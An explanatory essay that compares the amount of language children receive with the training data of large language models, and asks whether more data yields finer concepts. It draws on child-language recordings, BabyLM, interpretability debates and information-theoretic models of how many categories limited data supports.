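# Human and language-model data budgets, and whether more data gives models finer concepts than people can follow

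## The question and the terms it needs

A child hears or reads roughly a hundred million words by early adolescence, while developers train a large language model (a program that learns language by predicting the next word of a text) on trillions. A learner's data budget is the total amount of language it receives, measured in words or tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. In either unit, the model's budget is at least ten thousand times the child's.

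Does a gap of that size change what concepts a learner ends up with? People use fairly coarse categories, possibly because they never meet enough examples to support finer ones. If so, a learner with ten thousand times the examples might divide the world far more finely, perhaps too finely for a person to follow. Researchers who study the insides of trained models have discussed a version of this worry since at least 2019, though it is less clear that the amount of data has much to do with it.

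### Concepts and how fine they are

Here, a concept is a grouping of cases that a learner treats alike for some purpose, whether or not it has a word for the grouping. This is close to the usage in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which counts equivalence classes (sets of things that a learner treats as the same) among the concepts that people and machines form. The definition doesn't require a word because a missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept, in people or in models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which has separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has one. English speakers can still tell the two shades apart.

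Granularity is how finely a set of concepts divides the cases it covers. For example, four people could correctly classify the same animal on a railway platform as a bird, a sparrow, a house sparrow, or a member of the population that nests in the station roof, each concept finer than the last. Finer concepts support predictions that coarser ones don't. Knowing that the animal is a bird is enough to expect it to fly off when a train comes in. Someone who has watched the station for years might also know that its sparrows gather when the bakery kiosk opens, which would be false of the house sparrows in a park a mile away.

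A learner's concepts can differ from people's without being finer. A learner could sort birds into the same number of groups as an ornithologist does but draw the boundaries elsewhere, for example by grouping together all the birds that feed near people after rain. Evidence that a model groups things oddly therefore does not by itself show that it groups them finely. Several of the cases that Pierucci and colleagues imagine involve odd groupings of this kind. In one, a single internal pattern recurs when a model continues a melody, rotates a shape or extends a number sequence. Such a pattern would join things that people keep apart, which is nearly the opposite of making finer distinctions.

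### Abstraction and what forces it

Abstraction is keeping the information about a case that helps prediction and dropping the rest. Engineers call this lossy compression. Saving a photograph as a small file discards detail that viewers would hardly miss, and nobody can recover that detail from the small file. The concept "house sparrow" similarly keeps the diet, nesting habits and usual call, but drops one bird's missing tail feather and the minute it landed. What a learner can drop depends on what it has to predict. The missing feather is irrelevant to counting sparrows, but it may be the only useful detail for telling whether the same bird has come back.

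Hewitt and colleagues describe the same trade-off in vocabulary. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be so precise that nobody would need it again, while a word like "thing" applies to everything and gives a listener almost no information. The words that stay in use fall between these extremes. Pierucci and colleagues describe a similar pressure on artificial agents that learn to cooperate over a limited channel. The agents' messages need to carry only the distinctions a partner can use, and the other distinctions of ordinary language can disappear.

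So some abstraction is efficient. But a learner's concepts may also be coarser than would serve it best because it lacks something, and what it lacks matters a great deal.

The data limit is the bound on granularity that comes from having too few examples to tell a real distinction from chance. Suppose an observer has watched twelve sparrows at the station and twelve in the park, and eight of the station birds took crumbs from her hand, compared with five of the park birds. The station birds may be tamer, but twelve of each is too few to tell. She should keep treating them all as house sparrows, because splitting the group would halve the examples behind each of her expectations, and the difference may not exist. If she saw the same proportions in twelve thousand birds from each place, the difference would almost certainly be real, and the finer concept would be worth having.

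The memory limit is the bound set by having too little storage to keep every distinction the data would support. An observer with plentiful records from ten thousand stations might have excellent evidence that the sparrows at each station have their own habits, but still be unable to remember ten thousand sets of habits. She remembers the few dozen differences that matter most to her and ignores the rest.

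Both observers say only "house sparrow", so they look alike from the outside. More sightings would let the observer with twenty-four birds refine her categories, but would do little more for the observer with the overfull memory than help her choose which few dozen differences to keep. More storage would only help the observer with twenty-four birds memorise accidental details of those birds. A larger data budget therefore gives models finer concepts than people have only if a shortage of data keeps human concepts coarse and a shortage of storage doesn't keep models' concepts just as coarse.

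### Where the worry comes from

The worry about concepts that people cannot follow comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what trained networks compute internally. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (Hubinger, 2019), contains an early statement of it. The post describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought such research could help make artificial general intelligence safe (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). Hubinger presented the post as his own reading of Olah. In the comments on the Alignment Forum, Olah called it a pretty accurate description of his views and credited a wider circle of researchers with much of the thinking.

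One idea in the post is to learn from a model by inspecting it instead of deploying it. Developers mostly try to build systems that act in the world or answer questions. Olah's alternative is to train a model only to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it learned about the data, and let those insights guide people's own actions. Nick Cammarata named this "microscope AI". Olah's example is Google Translate. Ordinary users get translations from it, but a linguist using it as a microscope could study what it had learned about language in order to translate.

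Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described the idea as a two-step procedure. Developers first train a predictive model, using the tools to verify that it performs no optimisation (no internal search for whatever best serves some goal). They then use the tools to understand what the model learned, and use that understanding to inform human decisions. He left open whether prediction and optimisation can be cleanly separated, because a model that can report which action would be best has presumably searched for it in some way. It was also unclear how much work it would take to extract the knowledge. For many commercial uses, a better-informed human may be a poor substitute for a system that acts on its own, and Olah himself thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents.

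The scheme also depends on a person understanding what the tools reveal. Olah conjectured a curve relating a model's strength to how easy it is to interpret. Very simple models are easy to interpret. For example, a linear regression adds up a few weighted inputs, and anyone can read off its coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret, on Olah's account because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones that don't quite match the real thing. In still stronger models, the concepts become clearer again. His example is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this improvement to last until roughly human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

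The post attributes the confused concepts to a shortage of capacity, which is nearer to the memory limit than to the data limit. It does not claim that a larger data budget makes concepts alien, so anyone who cites the conjecture for that conclusion has added a premise. "Alien" is also a matter of degree. When a commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah replied that he could only speculate. It seemed to him that the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could still understand them with effort. On the downward slope he expected abstractions that are very useful to anyone who internalises them "but take more and more effort to understand", and he gave no point at which understanding becomes impossible.

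Daniel Filan argued in a later review under evhub's post that the evidence for the curve was thin. It came from image classifiers whose concepts looked close to human ones, but it was hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without a mechanistic account of how the networks built them. When researchers searched widely for the image that most strongly activates a single internal unit, they often got a bizarre picture of nothing in particular. Filan added that even a simple concept can be hard to recover from a network's wiring, as human concepts are for neuroscientists studying the brain. He thought Go was a fair test of the microscope idea. Players had learned a lot from the moves of strong open-source programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one. (There has since been more success in chess. Hewitt and colleagues cite work from 2023 that extracted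 new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.) Hubinger suspected that the curve slopes downward only because it assumes an unaided human reader, and that a reader with AI assistance might keep up.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "alien" concepts more carefully than earlier work did. It reserves the term for machine concepts that people could never understand, and excludes those they could acquire with effort or a good explanation. The paper conjectures that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour, but acknowledges that it gives no argument for this. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines pass human performance, though they think people can close part of it by coining and learning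 new words.

Pierucci and colleagues consider the strongest possibility, that a model uses distinctions no human concept adequately captures. They argue formally that there are far more ways to divide up a model's internal states than finite descriptions can pick out. They acknowledge that most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in the model's computation, so whether any trained model uses an indescribable one remains an empirical question. Their more useful observation is that most interpretability methods start from a human concept, such as refusal or sentiment, and look for its counterpart in the model. Finding many familiar concepts this way is therefore poor evidence that unfamiliar ones are absent.

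### The argument in five steps

The path from "more data" to "concepts people cannot follow" runs through five claims.

1. A learner can hold only the distinctions that its data can tell from chance.
2. Language models receive vastly more data than people do.
3. Models could therefore hold finer distinctions than people.
4. They do in fact hold finer distinctions.
5. People cannot follow those distinctions.

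For step 1, statistical theory gives the number of examples a learner needs before a split is worth making. It applies most cleanly to a learner that starts with no knowledge and gets no help. But a child whose mother points to a bird and says "that one's a wren" learns a distinction that the child's own sightings could not have established.

Step 2 requires counting, which involves choices. For instance, *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses 50 million words of child-directed speech, conversation, stories and subtitles to represent a child's early input. A child also sees and handles the things people talk about, which a word count omits.

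Step 3 holds only if data is the scarce resource, so estimates of how much brains and models can store matter. Sample efficiency, or how much a learner achieves with a given amount of data, matters too. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a child to learn the same distinction, then a data budget ten thousand times larger gives it an effective advantage of only about tenfold. Experiments that train models on a child-sized amount of text give some idea of how much less efficient models are.

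Evidence on step 4 has to come from trained models. For indirect evidence, researchers compare a model's predictions with human reading times and brain activity, and test whether the match gets worse as the data budget grows. A worse match would be consistent with finer concepts, but equally consistent with a model that has just memorised more names and facts. Researchers also look inside models for the distinctions themselves, but how fine those distinctions appear may depend on the measuring tool.

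Evidence for step 5 has to come from studies in which people try to learn distinctions they did not have before. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists limits that might stop them, including memory, processing speed and attention, and suggests that time, concise explanations and external aids could make up for all of these. Following a distinction takes more than locating it. Pierucci and colleagues stress that researchers may be able to find a pattern inside a model, change it and measure the effect on the output without knowing what the pattern stands for.

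Any of these claims can be false while others are true. Models might have enough data for finer concepts but use it to cover far more subjects than any person does, at about the granularity a specialist in each would use. Or they might make very fine distinctions that a patient person could learn in a week. The conclusion could also be true while the argument for it is wrong. A model might have concepts nobody can follow because of its architecture or training objective, in which case training it on a child's data budget would not make it any easier to understand.

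## How much language children and models receive

Researchers estimate how much language children receive by recording samples of their days, counting the words and multiplying. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) uses such counts to set rough limits on how much language people receive. His upper limit is about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by age twenty. Reading two or three 100,000-word books a week adds at least 10 million words a year, so Frank raises the upper limit to about 400 million for a literate twenty-year-old. His lower limit, for children whose families talk much less, is about 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by age five and, without any reading, perhaps 30 million by age twenty.

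Frank later posted the code for his graph under the username mcfrank (2024), so readers can calculate estimates for other ages. For a twelve-year-old, the lower limit is 14 million words and the upper limit is 235 million. The upper limit assumes that reading adds 250,000 words a week after age five. One twelve-year-old could therefore have received about sixteen times as many words as another.

### Where the hundred million comes from

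The figure of 100 million words comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child receives. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), its organisers, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, started from an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years, that makes 24 to 84 million words, which they rounded up to 100 million. Elsewhere they write that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) repeats this claim. Both ages are consistent with the estimate, since thirteen years at 7 million words a year is 91 million. But the figure is an upper limit for early adolescence, and a child in the middle of the range would have heard about 54 million words by age twelve.

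The yearly estimate comes from recordings of 329 English-speaking families recruited around Denver. On recording days, each child carried a recorder in a pocket for twelve hours, and software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby. The average was about 12,300 words a day, or 4.5 million a year. The yearly range of 2 to 7 million covers roughly one standard deviation either side of that average. The count includes speech the child overheard, but excludes television, other children's talk, and overlapping speech.

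The analysis also stopped at age four, so the last eight of the twelve years are extrapolated. The amount of adult talk stayed roughly level after the first five months, which partly supports assuming a constant rate. But a ten-year-old spends the day in a classroom and can read, so the rate may be different at that age.

Estimates of children's input also depend heavily on what counts as input. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, studied families in lowland Bolivia. Their estimate was four times as high when they included overlapping speech, background speech and non-linguistic vocalisations as when they counted only near and clear speech.

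The largest collection of data on how language input varies between children comes from *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023), which pooled more than 2,500 daylong recordings of children under about four from 12 countries. Software counted adult vocalisations per hour, so the results don't convert into a number of words. But in the recordings with manual transcripts, the count rose with the number of different words adults used (a correlation of at least 0.7), so a child who hears more talk probably also hears a wider range of words.

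Adult talk varied widely between recordings, and Bergelson and colleagues found that none of the factors they tested predicted it, including the child's age and sex, the number of languages the child was learning and the mother's education. But in the Denver recordings, children of mothers with a college degree heard 24% more words than other children. Two meta-analyses that Bergelson and colleagues discuss suggest a correlation of only about 0.1 between a family's social position and the overall amount of speech. The amount may well differ with social position, but it varies far more among families of similar position. In Denver, the top 2% and bottom 2% of families differed by about 20,500 words a day, or over 7 million a year.

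### What developers disclose

Developers report training totals in tokens, and the totals have grown quickly. BERT, a 2018 model that is small by today's standards, was trained on over 3 billion words, more than a person receives in a lifetime according to Warstadt and colleagues. Frank's comparison used GPT-3, trained on half a trillion tokens, and Chinchilla, trained on about a trillion. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) gives a total of approximately 15 trillion for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.

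Several Chinese developers have since disclosed about twice that. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that Z.ai raised its total from 23 trillion tokens to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, and SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists 29 trillion for Ant Ling's Ling-2.5-1T. DeepSeek gives more than 32 trillion for each of its two V4 models, while The Decoder puts the larger one at 33 trillion. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives the highest total in this group, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Small models can also have large data budgets. The same paper describes one with only 1.23 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens.

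The leading closed developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish how much data they train on. Frank noted in 2023 that many companies kept training sizes secret, and one of his figures, 3.6 trillion tokens for an unnamed industry model, came from a leak. More recently, *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) records that DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5-Omni came with full technical reports, whereas OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.5, which covers risks and safety tests. The most capable models may therefore have received more or fewer than 36 trillion tokens.

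### Three, four or five orders of magnitude

Frank's code converts tokens to words by multiplying by 0.75. By that conversion, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11.25 trillion words, or 112,500 times the hundred million words. The table gives the corresponding ratios for three people and three models.

| Person | Words received | GPT-3 (0.5 trillion tokens) | Llama 3 (15 trillion) | Qwen3 (36 trillion) |
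|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 62,500 times | 1.9 million times | 4.5 million times |
| Child of 12 or 13, BabyLM figure | 100 million | 3,750 times | 112,500 times | 270,000 times |
| Heavy reader aged twenty | 400 million | 940 times | 28,000 times | 67,500 times |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so these ratios run from about three orders to nearly seven. Estimates differ mostly because writers compare different people or different models. Frank gets three orders by comparing the models of 2023 with very well-read adults, and five by comparing those models with young children who hear little talk. Warstadt and colleagues keep the human figure at 100 million words and get three or four orders. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early development with 1 to 10 trillion for models, a difference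 of four to six orders.

The phrase "three to four orders of magnitude" is sometimes out of date. Trhlik and colleagues use it in the same sentence as Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and a thirteen-year-old's 100 million words, which are five orders apart. Five orders of magnitude is about right for a current model and a child in early adolescence.

### Examples per distinction

The total amount of language matters for learning concepts only because it affects how many examples of each concept a learner gets. If a word appears once in every 10 million words, a child who receives 100 million words encounters it about 10 times, while a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, encounters it about 1.1 million times.

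Ten examples might be enough to learn roughly what the word means, but they are too few to sort into smaller groups and compare. Suppose the word names a bird, and one use in a thousand mentions how the bird sings in winter. Only about one child in a hundred would come across such a mention, while the model would get about 1,100. If half of those came from the north of the country and half from the south, the model would have over 500 from each region to check for a regional difference. Whether that is enough depends on how large the difference is.

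A child gets ten examples of a word that occurs once in 10 million words, while the model gets ten examples of a word that occurs about once in a trillion, which would be too rare to appear in any ordinary dictionary.

How often people hear a word depends on how they live, but this calculation assumes that a word is equally common everywhere. The difference mostly works in people's favour, because they get many examples of the words that matter in their own lives. A beekeeper's daughter hears "smoker", meaning the can that calms the hive, hundreds of times, while a child down the road may never hear it in that sense. The average of ten doesn't show how much the two children's exposure differs.

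### Is a word to a child the same as a token to a model?

There are several reasons to doubt the comparison. Some narrow the gap for grammar, but children and models both get more than enough examples of grammar anyway, so the reasons that matter here are the ones that narrow it for concepts.

The least serious problem is about units. Tokens include punctuation and pieces of words, and the 0.75 conversion is for English, but Qwen3's total covers many languages. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) quotes a technical report that gives Kimi K2.5 about 15 trillion tokens of text and images together. Even if only a third of Llama 3's tokens were ordinary English prose, the rare word would still appear 375,000 times. This correction affects grammar and concepts equally, and it is too small to matter much for either.

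What children see, hear and touch is much more important. A child who hears "wren" while watching one also sees the bird's size, colour and movements. Frank lists sensory experience as one possible explanation for how children manage with so little language. Sensory experience narrows the gap mainly for concepts of things people can perceive. It helps less with concepts like "mortgage" or "alibi", and little with word order.

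Some indirect evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained small models on transcripts from 20 families whose young children wore head cameras. The models were given only the words, not what the children saw. When asked to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, one model scored 55% on average with a single family's transcripts and 67% with all 20. It stayed at chance (50%) on a test of everyday world knowledge. Perhaps families say little about the world because they can already see it. But world knowledge may need more text than the 20 families supplied, which was only about 2.8 million tokens, or about six months of hearing at the Denver average.

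Interaction also makes each word more useful. Adults simplify their speech for young children and respond to what the child just did. Frank writes on his blog, Babies Learning Language, that after a few years children use conversation to get information they want. A child who calls a wren a sparrow and is corrected gets an example right at the boundary between the two. Most of the text a model reads was not written in response to its mistakes, but developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which Frank thinks may serve part of the same purpose.

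Interaction narrows the gap for concepts, including fine ones if someone nearby knows the distinction, and simplified speech may help with grammar too. But if only speech addressed to the child counts, the figure of a hundred million words is too high, because it includes overheard speech. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of child-directed speech can vary tenfold or more across cultures and social groups.

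Evolution may have supplied some concepts before children hear their first word. Frank describes one theory in which infants have innate knowledge of objects, agents and events, and another in which the structure of the brain leads them to such knowledge quickly. In either case, a child would need few examples to distinguish a cat from a cushion, and a similar head start might help with grammar. This narrows the gap between children and models for coarse concepts that have long been useful. It would hardly help anyone distinguish two kinds of lease or two populations of sparrow, because evolution had no opportunity to prepare people for those distinctions. The head start therefore explains how children learn so much from little language, but it doesn't give them more evidence for fine distinctions.

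Repeated text is a more awkward problem, because a total counts copies as well as distinct text. Roughly a million appearances of a rare word could include many copies of the same few pages. Copies don't help to tell a real distinction from chance, because they add no independent evidence. If nine in ten appearances were copies, the model would have about 110,000 independent examples, still some 11,000 times the child's ten.

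Children also hear a lot of repetition, and everyday phrases such as "put your shoes on" may make up an appreciable part of the hundred million words. Duplication makes rare concepts harder to learn but has less effect on grammar, since common constructions still appear in many different sentences.

Researchers also disagree about whether a second reading should count. Under the BabyLM rules, repeated passes over a text did not count as more text, partly because people may replay memories, but this can make a small data budget misleading. Trhlik and colleagues report that one leading BabyLM model went through its training text 1,500 times, which is about 150 billion words for a corpus of roughly 100 million. No child gets nearly that many repetitions, although the model had no more independent examples than the rules allowed.

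Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, increases the amount of training data without adding observations of the world. If the model that wrote it did not distinguish two populations of sparrow, a trillion more tokens of its writing would contain no evidence that they differ. Synthetic data can still be useful for teaching. Feng and colleagues found that additional data improved models' performance on meaning and world knowledge more when the data was simple dialogues written by GPT-4 than when it was transcripts of family conversations. The dialogues state things that families leave unsaid, but GPT-4 first had to learn those things from other data.

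Synthetic text therefore reduces the model's real data advantage over children for learning new, fine concepts. It reduces that advantage much less for grammar, because fluent machine-written sentences are good examples of grammar. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can say how large these reductions are. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data, but that DeepSeek's technical report names no specific datasets.

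The gap for concepts narrows most when we account for how words are spread across subjects. A person's words come from one life, while a model's come from millions of people writing on every subject they write about. Suppose the beekeeper's daughter grows up to keep bees. If she has received 400 million words and a tenth of them concerned bees, that is 40 million words. If bees take up one word in 100,000 of Llama 3's training text, the model has read about 110 million words on them. The ratio of the model's words to hers falls from 28,000 overall to less than three for bees. Both proportions are invented, and a more popular subject would favour the model. But the ratio can be thousands of times smaller when the model is compared with the right specialist on one subject than when total words are compared. This hardly changes the comparison for grammar, because every fluent speaker practises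 grammar whatever the subject.

The writing of millions of people does contain evidence from many more places than any one specialist can observe. A beekeeper knows her own hives and a few neighbours'. A model might find a pattern across ten thousand keepers' accounts that none of them could have noticed, such as a difference between bees that every keeper calls by the same name. But each keeper chose what to write down, and usually described the bees using categories that beekeepers already had. If they all left out a detail, more accounts of the same kind would not supply it.

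## Why limited data forces coarse categories

A category is useful if it helps a learner predict something. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose every sparrow at a station takes crumbs from people's hands, no sparrow in a nearby park does, and an observer meets equal numbers of both. An observer who knows where a bird lives then knows whether it will take a crumb, so dividing the sparrows by place provides one bit of information per bird. If sparrows in both places took crumbs equally often, the division would provide no information about whether a bird will take one.

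The observer with twenty-four birds saw eight of her twelve station birds take crumbs, and five of the twelve in the park. In that sample, knowing where a bird lives gives about 0.046 bits of information about whether it takes crumbs, but some of this is probably spurious. Even if the two populations were equally tame, her counts would match in only about one sample in six, just as two people who each toss twelve coins seldom get the same number of heads. Any mismatch, in either direction, raises the measured information above zero. Mutual information is never negative, so these errors don't cancel out, and on average a small sample makes a useless division look informative.

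Extra categories make this worse because each one is based on fewer examples. In the extreme case, the observer could put each of her birds in its own category. The categories would then perfectly separate the birds that took crumbs from those that didn't, and the measured information would rise to 0.995 bits, but they would not help her predict what the twenty-fifth bird would do.

### What an extra category costs

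Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, calculated how much spurious information to expect and subtracted it. They started from the information bottleneck, a method that Bialek had devised with Tishby and Pereira. It sorts cases into categories that keep as much information as possible about some chosen outcome while dropping as much as possible of everything else, which is nearly the definition of abstraction used here. With unlimited data the method has no best number of categories, since a finer division never predicts worse than a coarser one. With C categories, K possible outcomes and N observations, the correction is:

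corrected information = measured information − (K × C) / (2 ln 2 × N)

The natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, converts the result to bits. Each added category brings K more frequencies to estimate, and each estimate adds about 0.72/N bits of spurious information on average. With each added category, the measured information rises, usually by less than before, while the subtracted term rises by a fixed amount. The corrected figure therefore peaks or levels off, and the number of categories at that point is the most the data can support.

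The fuller version of the correction uses (K − 1) × (C − 1) in place of K × C. With a hundred outcomes, this changes the penalty for an added category by only 1%. The sparrow example has just two outcomes, and there the two formulas disagree about whether to split the category. Under the fuller version, twenty-four birds should produce about 0.030 bits by chance, which leaves 0.016 of the observer's 0.046 bits and makes the split worthwhile. Under the shorter version, the penalty for the second category is 0.060 bits, which is more than the observer's 0.046, so the split isn't worthwhile.

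Neither verdict is very reliable, because the correction removes only the average spurious information, and samples vary around that average. If two populations were equally tame, about three samples in ten would still show a gap of three birds or more. If the observer saw the same proportions in 24,000 birds, the measured information would still be 0.046 bits, but the expected contribution of chance would fall to 0.00003 bits.

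Still and Bialek tested their method on artificial data with five known groups. They made 50 objects that each produced numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, and grouped the objects by the width of their curves. They sorted the numbers into 100 bins, which served as the outcomes. The method found all five groups when each object had an average of two or more observations per bin, but only four when the average was one.

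In a harder test, the groups differed only in their averages, sometimes by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation. With 2,000 observations of each object, the method still found all five groups. It failed when the groups overlapped heavily and data was scarce, and each time it found too few groups. With more observations, it found the missing ones.

### How many encounters a split needs

As an invented example, suppose a learner wants to predict which of 100 things will follow a certain word. Over N encounters with the word, an extra category adds 72/N bits per encounter. If dividing the word's uses into two categories saves 1 bit per encounter, the saving outweighs the added bits after about 72 encounters. If it saves only 0.01 bits, this takes about 7,200 encounters.

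N can count the learner's encounters with that one word instead of everything the learner has read. If the word makes up a millionth of the learner's experience, splitting it saves a millionth as much per word when averaged over all words, but there are a million times as many words, so the total saving is the same.

For the word that a child meets 10 times and a model 1.1 million times, a split would have to save the child 7.2 bits per encounter to be justified. No two-way split can save that much, because knowing which of two kinds a case belongs to supplies at most one bit. The model could justify any split that saves more than about 0.00007 bits per encounter, which is roughly what a learner gains by discovering that one kind does something 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%. For a specialist who met the word 10,000 times, the threshold would be about 0.007 bits.

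These figures depend heavily on the assumed hundred outcomes. People often care about a single question with two answers, for which the loss from a split is 0.72/N bits under the fuller formula. Suppose a child meets ten dogs, five of them on chains, and four of the chained dogs snap at him while none of the others do. Dividing dogs into chained and unchained saves about 0.61 bits, compared with a loss of 0.07. Ten examples are enough to justify the split when the difference is large and the child needs to predict only one thing.

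A language model has a harder task, because it has to predict the next token from a very large vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, splitting a category would have to save about 0.066 bits per encounter to be worthwhile after 1.1 million encounters. The real threshold is probably much lower, because most tokens never follow a given word. Still, a learner that has to predict everything needs more examples for each new category than one that has to answer only a single question, which reduces the model's advantage.

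The formula is also least reliable for samples as small as the child's. It is the first term of a series, and Still and Bialek derived it by assuming enough observations to put the estimated frequencies close to the true ones. They could not guarantee that the series converges, although in numerical experiments the first term came surprisingly close to the total error. Ten encounters spread over a hundred outcomes are far fewer than the derivation assumes. They are certainly too few to estimate the frequencies well, but the figure of 7.2 bits shouldn't be taken literally.

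Two further assumptions make the formula too strict for many learners. The first is that each case belongs wholly to one category. The derivation gives a lower expected error for a learner that assigns cases to categories by degrees. The second is that the learner knows nothing in advance. A birdwatcher who already knows that many species sing differently in different regions needs fewer recordings to accept that one more species does.

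### Simpler theories and broader distinctions

Scientists face a similar choice when they decide how many parameters to put in a theory. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) asked which starting assumptions let an experimenter learn the most from a limited experiment. If the experimenter will toss a coin of unknown bias only once, the best choice is to consider just two possibilities, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. One toss can't distinguish a fair coin from a slightly bent one, so it doesn't help to treat them as separate possibilities. With more tosses, the best set of possibilities includes more intermediate biases. By their formulas, the number of possibilities grows roughly as the number of tosses to the power 2/3.

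Their next example is a radioactive sample with equal amounts of two isotopes. The experimenter counts Geiger clicks at two different times to work out how fast each isotope decays. When the counts are very noisy, the best assumptions allow only the extremes, in which an isotope either never decays or decays immediately. As the counts improve, the best assumptions first expand to include cases where both isotopes decay at the same rate, so the experimenter is treating the two as one kind of thing. Separate rates become worthwhile only with much better data. Mattingly and colleagues estimate very roughly that this takes fifty times as many repetitions, perhaps a year's data instead of a week's.

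Mattingly and colleagues remove superfluous parameters because a simpler theory can extract more information from the same data. This reason is separate from the usual concern about fitting noise, which doesn't justify removing a parameter that has almost no visible effect on predictions. Mattingly and colleagues add that realistic theories often contain parameters that centuries of data would not reveal, and that measuring those would take a different kind of experiment.

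These results suggest that in some subjects, concepts may become finer only very slowly as data increases. If each new parameter took fifty times as much data as the one before, a language model with 110,000 times as many encounters as a child could support only about three more parameters. The constant factor of fifty is an assumption, but in many scientific models each parameter is harder to measure than the last by a roughly constant factor.

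In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how a simple network with two layers of adjustable weights learns to predict an item's properties. In their smallest example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each item has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

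Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into separate distinctions and gives each one a strength. The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between birds and fish because it accounts for more of the table. Saxe and colleagues showed that the time the network takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a logarithmic factor. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, and birds from fish later. In between, it increasingly predicts that salmon can fly, because it has learned that a salmon is an animal but not yet that it is a different sort of animal from a canary. A network with one layer learns all the distinctions at about the same time and never makes this mistake, so the order depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

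The order of learning also depends on how sharply categories differ, which need not match how broad they are. When middle-level categories such as "bird" differ from one another especially sharply, they have an advantage over both broader and narrower ones. That could help explain why people learn names like "bird" faster than names like "animal" or "robin".

Time in this theory means repeated passes through one fixed set of examples, so the result is not directly about the size of the data budget. (The two are hard to separate in a model that reads most of its text only once, since longer training then means more text.) But Saxe and colleagues also derived a threshold that does depend on the number of examples. It concerns a category hidden among many irrelevant items and features, and they define the category's coherence as follows:

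coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

If a category's coherence is 1 or less, the network does not learn it. For example, suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 and a category has 20 items that tend to share 40 features. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, its coherence is 0.63, so the network does not learn it. If the learner sees four times as many items of every kind, the category has 80 items out of 4,000. It is still 2% of the items, but its coherence doubles to 1.26, so the network can learn it.

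### Complex learners with little data

A learner with little data can still be complex. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues review evidence in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* that simpler models are not always better, even when data is limited. One of their examples fits curves of increasing complexity to points from a cubic equation, which has four coefficients. A straight line is too simple, and a curve with about twenty coefficients follows the noise and predicts badly. But a curve with about a thousand coefficients, far more than it needs to pass through every point, predicts well again. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because the prediction error falls, rises and falls again as the number of coefficients grows.

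The thousand-coefficient curve does well because common fitting procedures tend to produce a smooth curve out of the many that would fit the points. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how many distinctions it makes. A huge network trained on a child's ten examples might generalise sensibly, but it would have no better evidence than the child about which finer divisions of those examples are real. Dubova and colleagues note that it is unclear how well such complex models generalise to entirely new settings.

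Another way to cope with scarce data is to avoid choosing a single model. Climate scientists, for example, combine forecasts from dozens of models that make different assumptions. The observer with twenty-four sparrows could similarly keep her general expectations about house sparrows but expect the station birds to be slightly tamer, adjusting the difference as she saw more birds. She would then treat the station birds as partly distinct from other house sparrows, without putting them in a fully separate category.

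The claim that limited data forces coarse categories holds most strictly for a learner that has to commit itself, for instance by choosing a word or acting on its best guess. The claim is weaker for a learner that can hedge, which may keep a very fine distinction but give it little weight until more evidence arrives. Until then, the learner still can't benefit much from the distinction.

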